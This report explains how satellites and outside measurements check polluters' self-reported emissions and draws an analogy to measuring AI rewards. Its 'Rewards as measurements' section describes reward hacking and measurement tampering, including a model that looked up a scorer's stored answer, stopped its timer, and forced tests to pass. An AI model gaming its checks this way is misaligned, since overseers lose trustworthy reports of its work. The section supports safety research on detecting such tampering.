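# Satellite and ambient checks on reported emissions, and what they teach about measuring AI rewards with several signals

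## What is reported, what is measured from outside, and why compare them?

Governments regulate air pollution and greenhouse gases largely using figures that the polluters supply. A power station reports how much sulphur dioxide left its chimney, an oil company how much methane escaped from its wells, and a city how dirty its air was last winter. These figures are self-reports, meaning that they come from the party that will be judged on them. Until fairly recently, a regulator who doubted a self-report had to send an inspector. Satellites now measure emissions from the same chimneys and oilfields, and researchers who compare the two sets of figures have found that many reports are wrong and some look falsified.

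Engineers who train AI systems on automatic scores have a related worry, since a system can sometimes raise its score without doing the work. A second measurement is an obvious remedy in both fields, but it can fail in either. In this report, a measurement channel is one source of information about an outcome, such as a chimney instrument, a satellite or a set of software tests. A cross-check compares one channel with another obtained separately.

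### Emission factors

The cheapest way to produce an emissions figure is not to measure emissions at all. An emission factor is an assumed amount of pollutant per unit of something easier to count, for instance kilograms of dust per tonne of coal. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a large compilation of these factors under the name AP-42. In its introduction to the compilation, EPA (2020) gives the general formula:

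E = A × EF × (1 − ER/100)

E is the emissions, A the amount of activity, EF the emission factor, and ER the percentage of emissions that the plant's control equipment removes. Suppose a plant burns 100,000 tonnes of coal, with a factor of 10 kilograms of dust per tonne and a filter that is assumed to catch 99% of the dust. The plant reports 10 tonnes of dust. If the filter really catches 95%, the plant emits 50 tonnes but still reports 10 until somebody corrects the assumed percentage. EPA asks that the removal percentage account for periods when the equipment malfunctions, but this works only if someone records those periods.

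The factors are averages, so roughly half of all sources emit more than their factor implies. EPA advises against using them as permit limits for that reason. Some factors come from tests whose results differ fivefold or more, even after allowing for the main differences in process. EPA also warns that firms tend to test equipment when it is new and running well, which may bias the results (presumably downwards). That text dates from 1995, but EPA's *Basic Information of Air Emissions Factors and Quantification*, a web page last updated in April 2025, has the same formula and warning about permits.

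An inventory is a compiled estimate of emissions by source or area, and most inventories rely on emission factors. If a factor is right on average, the errors for plants above and below it roughly cancel when many sources are added up. But if the factor is too low because the tests came from well-run plants, every entry is biased low, and so is the total. Governments often calculate the methane figures they send to the United Nations by multiplying generic factors by activity data that are themselves hard to determine, according to the Salata Institute's *Worldwide Inference of National Methane Emissions by Inversion of Satellite Observations* (2025), a Harvard research brief.

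Oil and gas companies benefit from low reported emissions partly because of investors. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, quotes an analyst who told a private trade-group meeting in 2023 that a stricter federal method for reporting methane would be a "major PR headache". In 2025 a consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise four to ten times under the new method. Another consultant, in spring 2026, expected a rise of about 16%. These industry forecasts differ widely and are relayed by a campaigning climate news site, but both imply that reported methane could rise without any change in what the wells and tanks leak.

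For a while, there was also a direct financial motive. A 2022 US law provided for a charge on waste methane, but EPA's *Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W* records that the agency removed the regulation behind it in May 2025. The reporting programme may shrink too. About 8,200 large emitters have had to report their greenhouse gases every year, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026), and EPA used their reports to compile its inventory. In September 2025 the agency proposed permanently ending the requirement for 46 categories of source. It then moved the deadline for the 2025 reports to 30 October 2026, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Santarsiero reports that many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep the programme while lobbying to loosen its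 methane method.

### Stack monitors

A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) is an instrument in a plant's chimney, or stack. Tang, Xue and colleagues (2020) describe its three parts in *Air pollution emissions from Chinese power plants*: a sampling system that draws off and filters flue gas, an analyser that measures the concentration of each pollutant, and a computer that collects and transmits the readings. They obtained hourly readings from 4,622 Chinese power-plant stacks for 2014 to 2017, covering 96–98% of the country's thermal generating capacity. They wanted to replace average emission factors, which assign the same value to every plant of a broad type, with readings from each plant.

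Tang and colleagues still had to use some factors. A CEMS measures concentration, in grams of pollutant per cubic metre of gas, but calculating a yearly tonnage also requires the volume of gas. Chinese emission standards limit concentrations, so plants often left out the flow readings, and 30–43% of them were missing, depending on the year. The researchers therefore multiplied the fuel each plant burned by a theoretical volume of flue gas per tonne of fuel, taken from a national survey. Where concentration readings were missing for up to a day, they followed official guidance and filled the gap with the average of the nearest valid readings before and after. Missing concentration readings made up only about 1% of operating hours, so filling them in hardly affects a national total. It could matter for a single plant, because a very dirty hour would be recorded as an ordinary one if its reading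 were missing.

American power plants also report a mix of stack measurements and calculations from fuel. EPA's *Emissions Monitoring and Reporting* describes the federal rule, Part 75, which requires most large fossil-fuel plants to continuously measure and report carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx, the sum of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide). EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2024) reports that 75% of generating units measure NOx in the stack, but only 15% measure sulphur dioxide there, while 73% calculate it from the fuel. These percentages count units, not tonnes of pollution. The sulphur all comes from the fuel, so fuel records provide much of the information needed to calculate sulphur dioxide emissions, whereas NOx depends heavily on the flame's temperature and air supply.

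In both countries, plants are responsible for their own monitors. Chinese firms on the government's list of major polluters must install and maintain the equipment, or hire a third party to do so, and connect it to the environment ministry's online platform. Dialogue Earth's *People power* reports that this network covers around 25,000 plants, which produce over 75% of China's industrial emissions. In the United States, plants submit their monitoring data to EPA, which uses software to run thousands of checks on the data and audits some of the plants.

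A plant that reports a low reading avoids fines. It may also save money on the power and chemicals its pollution controls use. Governments know about this incentive and have made rules against acting on it. Tang and colleagues describe random on-site inspections at least every quarter in China, regular calibration of the instruments, and criminal penalties for firms that delete, distort or forge data. How well these safeguards have worked has to be judged from the falsification cases.

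Stack data can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest, and some of these errors make a plant look worse than it is. For example, concentrations may spike just after a plant switches off its production equipment, because less air is moving through the duct. University of Chicago researchers who spent eight months on the Chinese data found 12,596 apparent violations and, after checking by hand, accepted 5,366 of them as real. China's environment ministry said in 2016 that on-site measurements take precedence over automatic ones as evidence. A CEMS reading is therefore weak proof of either an offence or good conduct.

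### Ambient stations

An ambient monitor on a roof or beside a road measures how polluted the air is where people breathe it. Its reading combines pollution from every source upwind and varies from day to day with the weather, so it cannot by itself identify one plant as the source.

Public authorities usually run these stations, but this is a limited safeguard because governments can also be held accountable for the readings. In the United States, an area that breaches a national air-quality standard has to plan for improvement and faces tougher permit rules for new industry. In China, the central government sets air-quality targets and takes them into account when it assesses local officials. The local government then has a reason to want low readings, just as the plant does.

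A city government may also share the plant's interests. Shaoda Wang, one of the Chicago researchers, told Dialogue Earth that penalties on polluters can hurt local growth, and that large polluters can use their economic weight to "capture" the local regulator. When the station's readings are low, the city government avoids pressure from higher officials and a fight with its biggest taxpayers.

### Outside measurements and two kinds of independence

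An outside measurement comes from an instrument that the reporting party neither owns nor runs, which might be on an aircraft, the roof of a foreign embassy, or a satellite. None of these instruments gives the true emissions directly. A satellite, for example, measures the total amount of a gas between the ground and the top of the atmosphere, called a column, and researchers have to combine it with wind data to infer an emission rate. For a single chimney on a single day, a well-kept continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) will usually be far more precise than an outside measurement.

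The outside measurement is still useful because it can be compared with the reported figure. If the two channels disagree by more than their known uncertainties, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement alone does not show which. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it can occur when both channels are right, when both contain the same error, or when somebody has adjusted both.

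People often say that a good second channel should be "independent", which can mean two things. Two channels that read a true value x as x + e₁ and x + e₂ have independent errors if knowing e₁ does not help predict e₂. They have separate control if the measured party cannot influence both by the same means. The first property depends on how the instruments and calculations work, and the second on who has access to them.

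Two measurements can have independent errors even when the same company controls both. A coal plant, for example, can calculate its sulphur dioxide emissions from its fuel records and also measure them with a stack monitor. Sulphur dioxide weighs about twice as much as the sulphur in it, so a plant without sulphur controls that burns 100,000 tonnes of coal containing 1% sulphur will emit about 2,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, less a little that stays in the ash. EPA considers this method, called a material balance, suitable where most of the material ends up in the air, as with sulphur in fuel. The balance will be wrong if the coal samples were unrepresentative or the scales were off, and the monitor will be wrong if its analyser drifts. These faults are unrelated, so comparing the two results is a good way to catch honest mistakes. But the errors stay independent only if nobody coordinates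 them. Because the same company keeps the fuel records and the monitor, a manager who wanted to report 1,500 tonnes could write 0.75% sulphur in the fuel log and adjust the analyser to match.

Indonesian coal shows the reverse case, in which control is separate but the errors are not independent. The study behind the Salata Institute brief estimated methane emissions for 161 countries in 2023 using satellite observations, which no Indonesian mining company or ministry can alter. However, the calculation starts from each country's own report and moves away from it only as far as the observations justify. Worldwide, the resulting estimate of total human-caused emissions was 15% above the reports. Over Indonesia, the world's second-largest coal producer, there were too few observations to correct the low figure for coal-mine methane. An auditor who compared the report with the satellite-based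 estimate would find them close together but learn almost nothing from the agreement, because the estimate inherits whatever error the report contains.

### Rewards as measurements

Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a program or another AI model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, is a measurement of what the designers want, but it can be inaccurate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes an example. Asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, OpenAI's o3 model wrote code that looked up the correct answer the scoring program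 had already computed and stopped the timer from waiting for the processor to finish. The result looked both correct and almost instantaneous. METR's tests gave the model no reward, and METR attributes the behaviour to a habit from training. Measurement tampering is a narrower term for cases where a system alters the measurements themselves so that a bad outcome looks good. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, apply it to systems that subvert several measurements at once, such as a coding model that forces its unit tests, small automatic checks on a program, to pass. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes this from reward tampering, in which the system changes the reward calculation and leaves the measurements alone.

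In the comparison with AI, the plant stands for the trained system, the stack monitor for the reward signal, and the satellite for a second signal that the engineers obtain separately.

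## How does a satellite image become an emission rate?

A satellite records sunlight that has passed through the air and bounced off the ground. Researchers calculate an emission rate from this light using weather models and, for some gases, chemistry models. Each stage of the calculation adds error, and some errors are as large as the misreporting a regulator might want to catch.

### From sunlight to a column

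The instrument is usually a spectrometer, a camera that separates light by wavelength. Every gas absorbs some wavelengths more than others. Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) absorbs blue light, and methane absorbs shortwave infrared light at around 1,600 and 2,200 nanometres. The more gas there is along the light's path, the darker those wavelengths look from orbit. In the simplest case:

I = I₀ × exp(−σ × S)

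I₀ is the light that would reach the satellite without the gas, I is the light that reaches it, σ is how strongly one molecule absorbs, and S is the number of molecules along the path per unit of area. Laboratories have measured σ, so a researcher who knows I and I₀ can solve for S. If the gas dims a wavelength by 2%, σ × S is about 0.02. Dimming of 4% means there is about twice as much gas.

I₀ is unknown, since dark soil can look much like bright soil under a cloud of gas. A spectrometer with fine wavelength resolution can separate the two because the gas's absorption varies sharply between neighbouring wavelengths, while the brightness of soil changes smoothly. Researchers fit the sharp variation and discard the smooth part. Land-survey satellites such as Landsat and Sentinel-2 record only a few broad bands of colour, which blur this pattern. Varon, Jervis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying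 NOx point sources with Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellite observations*, mapped NO2 with these satellites by comparing each image with one of the same place on another day. The quality of that reference image was the main limit on where they could detect plumes.

S is still the amount of gas along a slanting path, whereas the column is the amount directly above a patch of ground. The ratio of S to the column is called the air mass factor. With the sun at 45 degrees and the satellite overhead, the light's path is 1.41 times the thickness of the atmosphere on the way down and equal to it on the way up, so geometry alone gives a factor of 2.41. The real factor also depends on the brightness of the ground, how much the air scatters light, and the height of the gas. The researcher therefore has to assume a vertical profile for the gas before calculating how much of it there is.

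The assumed vertical profile can matter a lot. TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument, maps NO2 worldwide every day in pixels of about 3.5 by 5.5 km. Its standard data product takes the vertical profiles from a model with grid cells about 100 km wide, far too coarse to resolve a power station's plume. Kuhlmann, Koene and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal variability of NOx emissions from power plants*, added the plume to the profiles and recalculated the columns from the same recorded light. In their example, the columns at the centre of the plume rose by 30–40%.

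### A single methane plume

The air above each square metre of ground already holds about 11 grams of methane. A leak adds a little more, which the analyst has to separate from this background. Analysts usually estimate the background from the pixels beside the plume, subtract it, outline what remains, and add up the excess inside the outline. A plume that covers half a square kilometre with an average excess of 1 gram per square metre contains 500 kg of leaked methane.

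To turn this mass into a rate, the analyst needs to know how long the source took to emit it, and the wind provides the clock:

rate = wind speed × excess mass ÷ plume length

If the plume is 1,500 m long and the wind blows at 3 m/s, the air takes 500 seconds to travel from one end to the other. The plume therefore holds what the source emitted in those 500 seconds. If that is 500 kg, the source emits 1 kg/s, or 3.6 tonnes per hour.

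Any percentage error in the wind speed becomes the same percentage error in the rate. From the same image, an analyst who took the wind to be 30% faster, at 3.9 m/s, would report 4.7 t/h, and one who took it to be 30% slower, at 2.1 m/s, would report 2.5 t/h.

Few plumes have a weather station next to them, so analysts take the wind from weather models. The supplement to a preprint from a Stanford-led group, *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, lists how fifteen teams did this for the same test site in Arizona. Most used a model's wind at a height of 10 m. The plume usually extends higher than that and mixes as it travels, so many teams convert the figure to an "effective" wind speed. One common formula is:

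effective wind = 0.34 × wind at 10 m + 0.44

A model wind of 7.5 m/s then becomes the 3 m/s used in the example. Other teams, including Carbon Mapper, a non-profit that uses its own satellite, don't apply this conversion. The coefficients depend on the instrument and on how the analyst outlines the plume, so they are another possible source of error. The UN's International Methane Emissions Observatory changed its coefficients for one instrument partway through the Stanford test, and its earlier estimates fell when it recalculated them.

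An analyst can also measure the excess methane along a cut across the plume instead of adding up the whole plume. In the example, the plume holds a third of a kilogram of excess methane per metre of its length, and multiplying by the 3 m/s wind speed again gives 1 kg/s. The analyst can average several such cuts and doesn't have to decide exactly where the plume ends.

### A whole region

These calculations need a visible plume from an identifiable place. Instruments built to image plumes have small pixels and a narrow view. GHGSat, a Canadian company, photographs sites of about 12 by 12 km with pixels 25 m across. Carbon Mapper's Tanager-1 images a strip about 20 km wide with 30 m pixels. Carbon Mapper (2026) announced the launch of a second Tanager on 1 October 2026. These images can often show which facility is leaking. But an oilfield may also contain thousands of leaks too small to see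 individually, and adding up the visible plumes leaves them out.

Area mappers measure the total emissions from an area instead. TROPOMI covers whole countries, but its pixels are so large that only the biggest plumes stand out, and researchers usually need months of data to see the pattern within an oilfield. MethaneSAT, which operated from March 2024 until it failed in June 2025, fell between the two types, with pixels of about 100 by 400 m and a view 220 to 440 km wide. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) uses its data to map emissions in cells of 4 by 4 km.

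They did this by inversion, meaning that they worked backwards from the observed gas to the emissions that would explain it. Leaving out some details of the instrument, the model is:

observed columns = transport sensitivities × emissions + background

Each transport sensitivity is the amount a column would rise if a given cell emitted one more tonne per hour. A computer model calculates these sensitivities by releasing imaginary particles at each observation and tracing them backwards along the wind for up to 28 hours. Only cells that the particles crossed can have contributed to the observation. The model assumes that emissions were constant over those hours. It also includes possible sources up to 300 km outside the image, since their methane may have blown in.

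A made-up case with two cells shows how the equations work. The wind blows from west to east, and the background is 1,900 parts per billion (ppb). Each tonne per hour (t/h) emitted from the western cell adds 2 ppb to the column above that cell and 1 ppb to the column above the eastern cell. Each t/h from the eastern cell adds 2 ppb to the column above that cell and nothing upwind. The satellite measures 1,910 ppb in the west and 1,915 ppb in the east. The western column is 10 ppb above the background, so the western cell emits 10 ÷ 2 = 5 t/h. Those emissions account for 5 of the 15 extra ppb in the east. The other 10 ppb come from the eastern cell, so it also emits 5 t/h.

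If the true background was 1,902 ppb, the same observations give 4 t/h in the west and 4.5 t/h in the east. An error of about 0.1% in the background has changed the total by 15%. Williams and colleagues therefore estimate the background along with the emissions.

A real MethaneSAT image of 220 by 440 km has up to about 6,000 cells and some 24,000 noisy observations, and many different emission maps would fit them about equally well. Williams and colleagues handle this with a Bayesian fit. They start with a lognormal probability distribution for each cell's emissions, which rules out negative values but allows a few very large ones. They then give more weight to maps that reproduce the observations, treating each observation as uncertain by 11 ppb, and draw 4,000 maps in proportion to these weights. The estimate is the average of the draws, and its uncertainty is the range that contains the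 middle 95% of their totals, to which they add another 20% for errors in the weather data. For the Permian basin in the southern United States, the estimate was 408 t/h with a range of 303 to 516, or about a quarter either way.

When the observations are too weak to determine a cell's emissions, the estimate stays close to the starting distribution, as it did for Indonesian coal mines.

Inventories are used after the inversion, which gives only the total methane per cell. A cell may contain both gas wells and cattle, so Williams and colleagues divide the total in the proportions given by existing inventories, supplemented with plumes that Carbon Mapper had detected at least three times. If the satellite finds 8 t/h in a cell where the inventories have 3 t/h from oil and gas and 1 t/h from cattle, then oil and gas are assigned 6 t/h. If the inventories had missed a large leak and the wells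 really emit 7 t/h, the satellite total would still be correct, but 1 t/h of the wells' methane would be attributed to cattle. So a satellite figure for total methane is a better check on an inventory than a satellite figure for one industry.

### Nitrogen dioxide and the missing half of the plume

Methane survives in the air for years, so what comes out of a leak is still there when it has drifted across the image. NO2 is harder. A power station emits its NOx mostly as nitric oxide, which the satellite cannot see. Ozone in the surrounding air converts much of it to NO2 over the following minutes, and within hours other reactions remove both gases. If the source is steady, the plume stops gaining mass once removal keeps pace with emission. At that point:

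rate = conversion factor × NO2 mass ÷ lifetime

The conversion factor is the ratio of total NOx to the NO2 that the satellite measures, and researchers conventionally weigh nitric oxide as if it were NO2. For a plume with 20 tonnes of NO2 and a lifetime of 4 hours, a conventional factor of 1.32, which implies that about three quarters of the NOx is already NO2, gives 6.6 t/h. A factor of 2 gives 10 t/h. If the plant reported 7 t/h, an inspector would conclude that it was honest using the first factor, but that it was hiding nearly a third of its emissions using the second.

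Both factors can be right, at different distances from the chimney. Kuhlmann and colleagues use a formula that earlier researchers fitted to detailed simulations of a plume:

factor = 1.6 × exp(−t ÷ 1,638) + 1.31

where t is the time since emission in seconds. The factor is 2.9 at the chimney, 1.9 after 27 minutes and 1.3 after two hours. The conventional value therefore suits old plumes, but satellites see the plumes of power stations best when they are young. Researchers including some at the Finnish Meteorological Institute (FMI) ran similar simulations and applied the results to two neighbouring power stations in South Africa. The best factors were more than 50% above the usual ones, according to FMI's *Analyzing nitrogen dioxide to nitrogen oxide scaling factors*, and they varied with the method and with the part of the plume that the analyst used.

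The lifetime is also uncertain, ranging from 1 to 5 hours in the simulations. With a lifetime of 2.5 hours instead of 4, the 20-tonne plume implies an emission rate of 10.6 t/h at the conventional factor and 16 t/h at a factor of 2.

Finer pixels help separate neighbouring plants but do not remove the chemistry problem. Varon and colleagues could distinguish two Saudi plants less than 3 km apart, which TROPOMI could not. But the plants' plumes were only about ten minutes old, so much of the NOx had probably not yet become NO2. Across five power stations, their estimates averaged about 11% below earlier figures, with a typical difference of 30% either way. The most direct comparison was at the Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming, where they estimated 600 kg/h and the plant's CEMS recorded 800 kg/h for the same hour.

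### Satellite estimates against plant reports

Kuhlmann and colleagues made a larger comparison, covering six European and twelve American power stations in 2021. They chose stations that emitted more than 3,000 tonnes of NOx a year and had official data. For the American plants, they had daily CEMS readings. European plants publish only annual totals, so they spread each total over the year in proportion to the electricity the plant generated.

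For the satellite estimate, they followed each plume for up to 30 km downwind. They fitted a bell curve on a sloping background to the NO2 across the plume to get the mass of NO2 per metre of plume, then multiplied this by the wind speed. Finally, they corrected for the nitric oxide that the satellite cannot detect and for the NOx that had decayed on the way.

They made these corrections in two ways. The "local" method takes the conversion formula from a simulation of one German plant, Jänschwalde, over two days in May 2018, and uses a fixed lifetime of 2.5 hours. The "global" method uses a worldwide chemistry model with grid cells more than 200 km wide, in which the lifetime is about 5 hours in summer and longer in winter. With the local method, typical correction factors are 1.70 for the conversion and 1.58 for the decay, so the researchers multiply the observed NO2 by roughly 2.7, and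 less than half of the final figure is gas that the satellite detected.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Local method against global method | 58% higher (± 8) |
| Local method against reports from all large sources within 30 km | 9% higher (± 20) |
| Global method against the same reports | 31% lower (± 12) |
| Local method against the report of the single plant | 34% higher (± 34) |

The local method's annual estimates also rise and fall with the reported emissions. A straight line through the 18 pairs has a slope of 1.05 ± 0.17, where 1 would mean that the satellite estimates increase by as much as the reported emissions. The reports account for 68% of the variation in the satellite estimates (R² = 0.68).

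This is good agreement, but the choice of chemistry matters more than anything else in the comparison. Somebody who had only the global method might have concluded that the plants were reporting too much. The local method looks right because it matches the reports, and because detailed simulations support it. Kuhlmann and colleagues recount that earlier satellite estimates often fell well below American CEMS readings, and that simulations of plumes then pointed to the chemistry as the cause. The researchers did not simply raise the correction until the satellite matched the chimneys, which would have made the comparison circular. They took it from a simulation of one plant and found that it worked fairly well at the others. Still, the stack readings helped to show which correction to trust, so satellite estimates that rely on it are not entirely separate from what plants report. (For a plant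 that falsifies its data this is not much of a problem, so long as most of the plants in the comparison were honest.)

Crowded areas cause the largest errors. The Hunter plant in Utah has another plant 25 km away. On one day their combined reported emissions were equivalent to about 17,500 tonnes a year, while the satellite estimate was 36,700. The method had treated the second plant's fresh NOx as if it had travelled from Hunter and decayed on the way, and so scaled it up to make up for the loss.

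Averaging over many days reduces some errors but not others. The researchers had between 38 and 170 usable images per plant. They assume a 30% error in each image from the chance of catching the plant on an unusual day. Averaging 100 images reduces this to 3%. They also assume a 10% error that all the images share, which averaging does not reduce.

### Releasing a known amount of gas

Comparing satellite estimates with reported emissions is a weak test when the reports are in doubt. For methane, researchers have a better one. They release gas through a flow meter while a satellite passes over, and ask analysts to estimate the amount without telling them the answer.

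Frances Reuland, Adam Brandt and colleagues published the largest such test in *Nature* on 14 October 2026. They made 481 releases in the Arizona desert during 2025, timed to coincide with passes by eleven satellites, and fifteen teams from nine countries analysed the images. The teams knew where the site was but not whether gas was flowing or how much, and about a third of the events were blanks in which no gas was released. Each team had to submit its results for each quarter of the year before the organisers revealed that quarter's metered rates.

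On clear days, instruments designed for methane detected 92–100% of the test plumes, according to a press release from Stanford and the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry (idw, *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos*, 2026). Scientific and commercial instruments adapted to the task detected 62–88%, and land-survey satellites detected 29–37%. Heath (2026) reports in *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* that the smallest reliably detected flows were about 50–200 kg/h under ideal conditions. TROPOMI did not take part because the organisers could not release enough gas for it to detect.

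The press release also states that AI-based analyses produced 79% false alarms. That figure is probably their share of all false alarms in the final data, and almost certainly not their error rate. In the preprint's supplement, AI-based methods found a plume in 58 of 302 empty scenes (19%), against 13 of 317 (4%) for other methods, so they accounted for 58 of the 71 false alarms, or about 82%. The difference in false-alarm rates was statistically significant for the land-survey satellites but not for the better instruments.

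Most estimates of the flow rate fell within 50% of the metered value, and overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* reported a similar result from an earlier, smaller test with 82 releases, in which 55% of the estimates were within 50% of the metered value.

Estimates from the same satellite varied widely between teams, which the average doesn't show. Eight teams analysed images from the German satellite EnMAP. The supplement fits a straight line to each team's estimates. For a release of 1,000 kg/h, the line for Kayrros, a French company, gives about 1,290 kg/h, while the line for Nanjing University gives about 650 kg/h. Both teams used the same formula for effective wind, but they took the wind from different weather models, and one outlined the plumes by hand while the other used software.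 Across all the teams, the submitted wind speeds agreed only weakly to moderately with the organisers' on-site measurements.

A second team's analysis of data from the same satellite can still be worth having if that team makes its own choices. Two teams that use the same weather model will share its errors.

The desert site was also close to ideal for measurement, with strong sun, bright and even ground, and a source at a known location. Errors are likely to be larger in cloudy or hilly areas. With errors of up to 50% even under good conditions, a single image is enough to detect an operator that reports 10 kg/h for every 100 kg/h it emits, but not one that reports 80.

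## What did satellites find about reported methane, and does it show cheating?

Satellites have found several times more methane over many oil and gas basins than official inventories list. Some of these gaps are far too large to be explained by errors in the satellite estimates, but most of the known gaps probably arose without anybody lying.

### Six oil and gas regions

Williams and colleagues combined 33 MethaneSAT images from May 2024 to May 2025, covering six regions that produce 11% of the world's onshore oil and gas. For the American regions, they compared the results with a version of EPA's national inventory that spreads emissions over a map. For the other regions, they used EDGAR and CAMS, two European databases that also rely on emission factors.

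| Region | Satellite estimate in t/h (95% range) | Inventory | Satellite relative to inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permian (US) | 408 (303–516), oil and gas | EPA, for 2020 | about 4 times |
| San Joaquin (US) | 30 (20–41), oil and gas | EPA, for 2020 | about 2 times |
| Amu Darya, Turkmen part | 188 (141–239), all methane | CAMS and EDGAR, for 2024 | 5.7 and 8.5 times |
| Amu Darya, Uzbek part | 100 (57–137), oil and gas | CAMS and EDGAR, for 2024 | similar |
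| Zagros (Iran and Iraq) | 251 (189–321), all methane | CAMS and EDGAR, for 2024 | close to CAMS, at or below EDGAR in most districts |

EPA's figure for the Permian is 104 t/h, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*, so even the low end of the satellite range is nearly three times as high. The sixth region, the Eagle Ford in Texas and Mexico, also had a fourfold gap for oil and gas on the US side.

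In the Turkmen region, there is a second reason to distrust the inventories. Emissions from the individual plumes in Carbon Mapper's satellite images add up to 20 t/h, after allowing for how often each source emits. EDGAR's total for the whole region, including its farms and the city of Mary, is 22 t/h, which would leave only about 2 t/h for all other sources.

Satellite estimates of emissions from waste in the three American regions roughly agreed with EPA's inventory. The estimates for agriculture were two to four times higher than the inventory, but Williams and colleagues advise caution about them. Because their inversion rules out negative emissions, errors in the wind data can add small, spurious emissions across the map, amounting to up to 15% of the total. Where the inventories list no other source, the method assigns these emissions to farms.

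The gap varies widely among counties in the Permian. Reeves County in Texas emitted about 49 t/h, ten times EPA's figure, while Eddy and Lea counties in New Mexico emitted about twice EPA's figures for them. The loss rate (methane emitted from oil and gas as a share of the methane in the gas sold) was 3.1% on the Texas side of the basin and 1.3% on the New Mexico side.

Since 2021, New Mexico has required operators to limit venting and flaring and check regularly for leaks, and they must capture 98% of their gas by the end of 2026. Texas has no such rules, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. A separate TROPOMI analysis cited by Williams and colleagues found that New Mexico's loss rate fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 2.1% in 2023. The rules are a plausible cause, though the two states' wells may differ in other ways. An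 inventory that applied the same emission factors in both states would miss this difference and fall furthest below the satellite estimate in Texas, which is the pattern here.

### Half of the world's onshore production

In February 2026 the MethaneSAT team published a first assessment of 45 regions, which together produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Emissions were 50% above EDGAR and EPA's inventory overall. In basins where gas supplies at least a fifth of the energy, they were three times as high as in the inventories. In basins that produce almost only oil, they were 30% lower. (The Permian is famous for its oil, but the figures in Williams and colleagues imply that about a third of its energy output is gas.)

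The assessment also found that 40% of the methane from production areas in eight American basins came from places with less than 7% of the output. Old wells that produce little can still leak a lot. An inventory that multiplied output by a fixed factor would assign these wells almost no emissions, however badly their owners maintained them.

Rob Jackson, an earth scientist at Stanford University who was not involved, told Inside Climate News that the results fit more than a decade of earlier research. He also noted that the assessment gives a single emissions intensity for each basin with no range of uncertainty, and that it divides emissions by the gas brought to market. Dividing by marketed gas greatly affects how basins compare. Williams and colleagues found that the Zagros region loses 18.6% of its marketed gas and the Permian 2.6%, but both emit 0.16 kg of methane per gigajoule of oil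 and gas energy. A basin that sells little of its gas will have a high loss rate even if its oil operations are no more polluting than those elsewhere.

Most of the researchers in both studies work for MethaneSAT or for the Environmental Defense Fund, which owned the satellite and campaigns for stricter methane rules. It therefore matters that the Permian estimate is similar to recent estimates from TROPOMI, which European governments operate.

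### National reports to the United Nations

Comparisons with national reports are closer to a test of self-reporting, because governments submit those figures themselves. *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation using high resolution inversions* (Shen, Jacob and colleagues, 2023) used 22 months of TROPOMI satellite data from 2018 to 2020. It estimated that oil and gas emitted 62.7 million tonnes of methane a year worldwide, give or take 11.5 million, which is 30% more than the 48 million in the national reports. Most of the difference came from the United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan. The paper's estimates for 24 oil, gas and coal basins had a correlation of 0.95 with measurements from field campaigns and showed no systematic bias.

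In the Harvard inversion of 2023 data behind the Salata Institute brief, the gap for oil and gas was almost the same, at 32%. The gap varies widely between countries. Emissions from oil and gas were 4.8 times the reported figure in Venezuela, 3.8 times in Turkmenistan and 1.55 times in the United States, according to the Salata Institute's *New tool lets anyone audit a country's methane claims* (2026).

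The American figure of 1.55 is much lower than the fourfold gap in the Permian partly because the two comparisons start from different official numbers. In 2023 the Environmental Defense Fund flew an aircraft version of its instrument over 12 American basins with about 70% of the country's onshore production. The flights implied emissions of 7.5 million tonnes a year, over four times EPA's estimate for the same areas. But the United States had reported more than that to the UN, about 8.5 million tonnes, for its whole oil and gas sector. The national total also covers pipelines and plants outside those basins, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that EPA's estimates for the producing areas are much further off than its national total, and that "four times the official figure" should not be applied to the whole country.

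For coal, the estimate in the first TROPOMI study was much closer to the reported total, at 32.7 million tonnes against 33 million. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because emissions per tonne of coal vary less between countries than emissions from oil and gas do, and because coal emissions come from relatively few facilities. But they found that coal mines emitted 1.8 times the reported amount in Australia and 4.8 times in Kazakhstan.

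GHGSat's images of individual sites give another possible reason. *Global energy sector methane emissions estimated by using facility-level satellite observations* (Jervis et al., 2025) reports methane detected from 3,114 oil, gas and coal sites in 2023. On average, the coal sites were visibly emitting 48% of the time and the oil and gas sites 16%. An inspector who visits an average oil or gas site at four random times a year has a 0.84⁴, or about 50%, chance of missing every emission, compared with 0.52⁴, or about 7%, at an average coal site. An honest company that tests its oil wells only occasionally could easily conclude that they don't leak.

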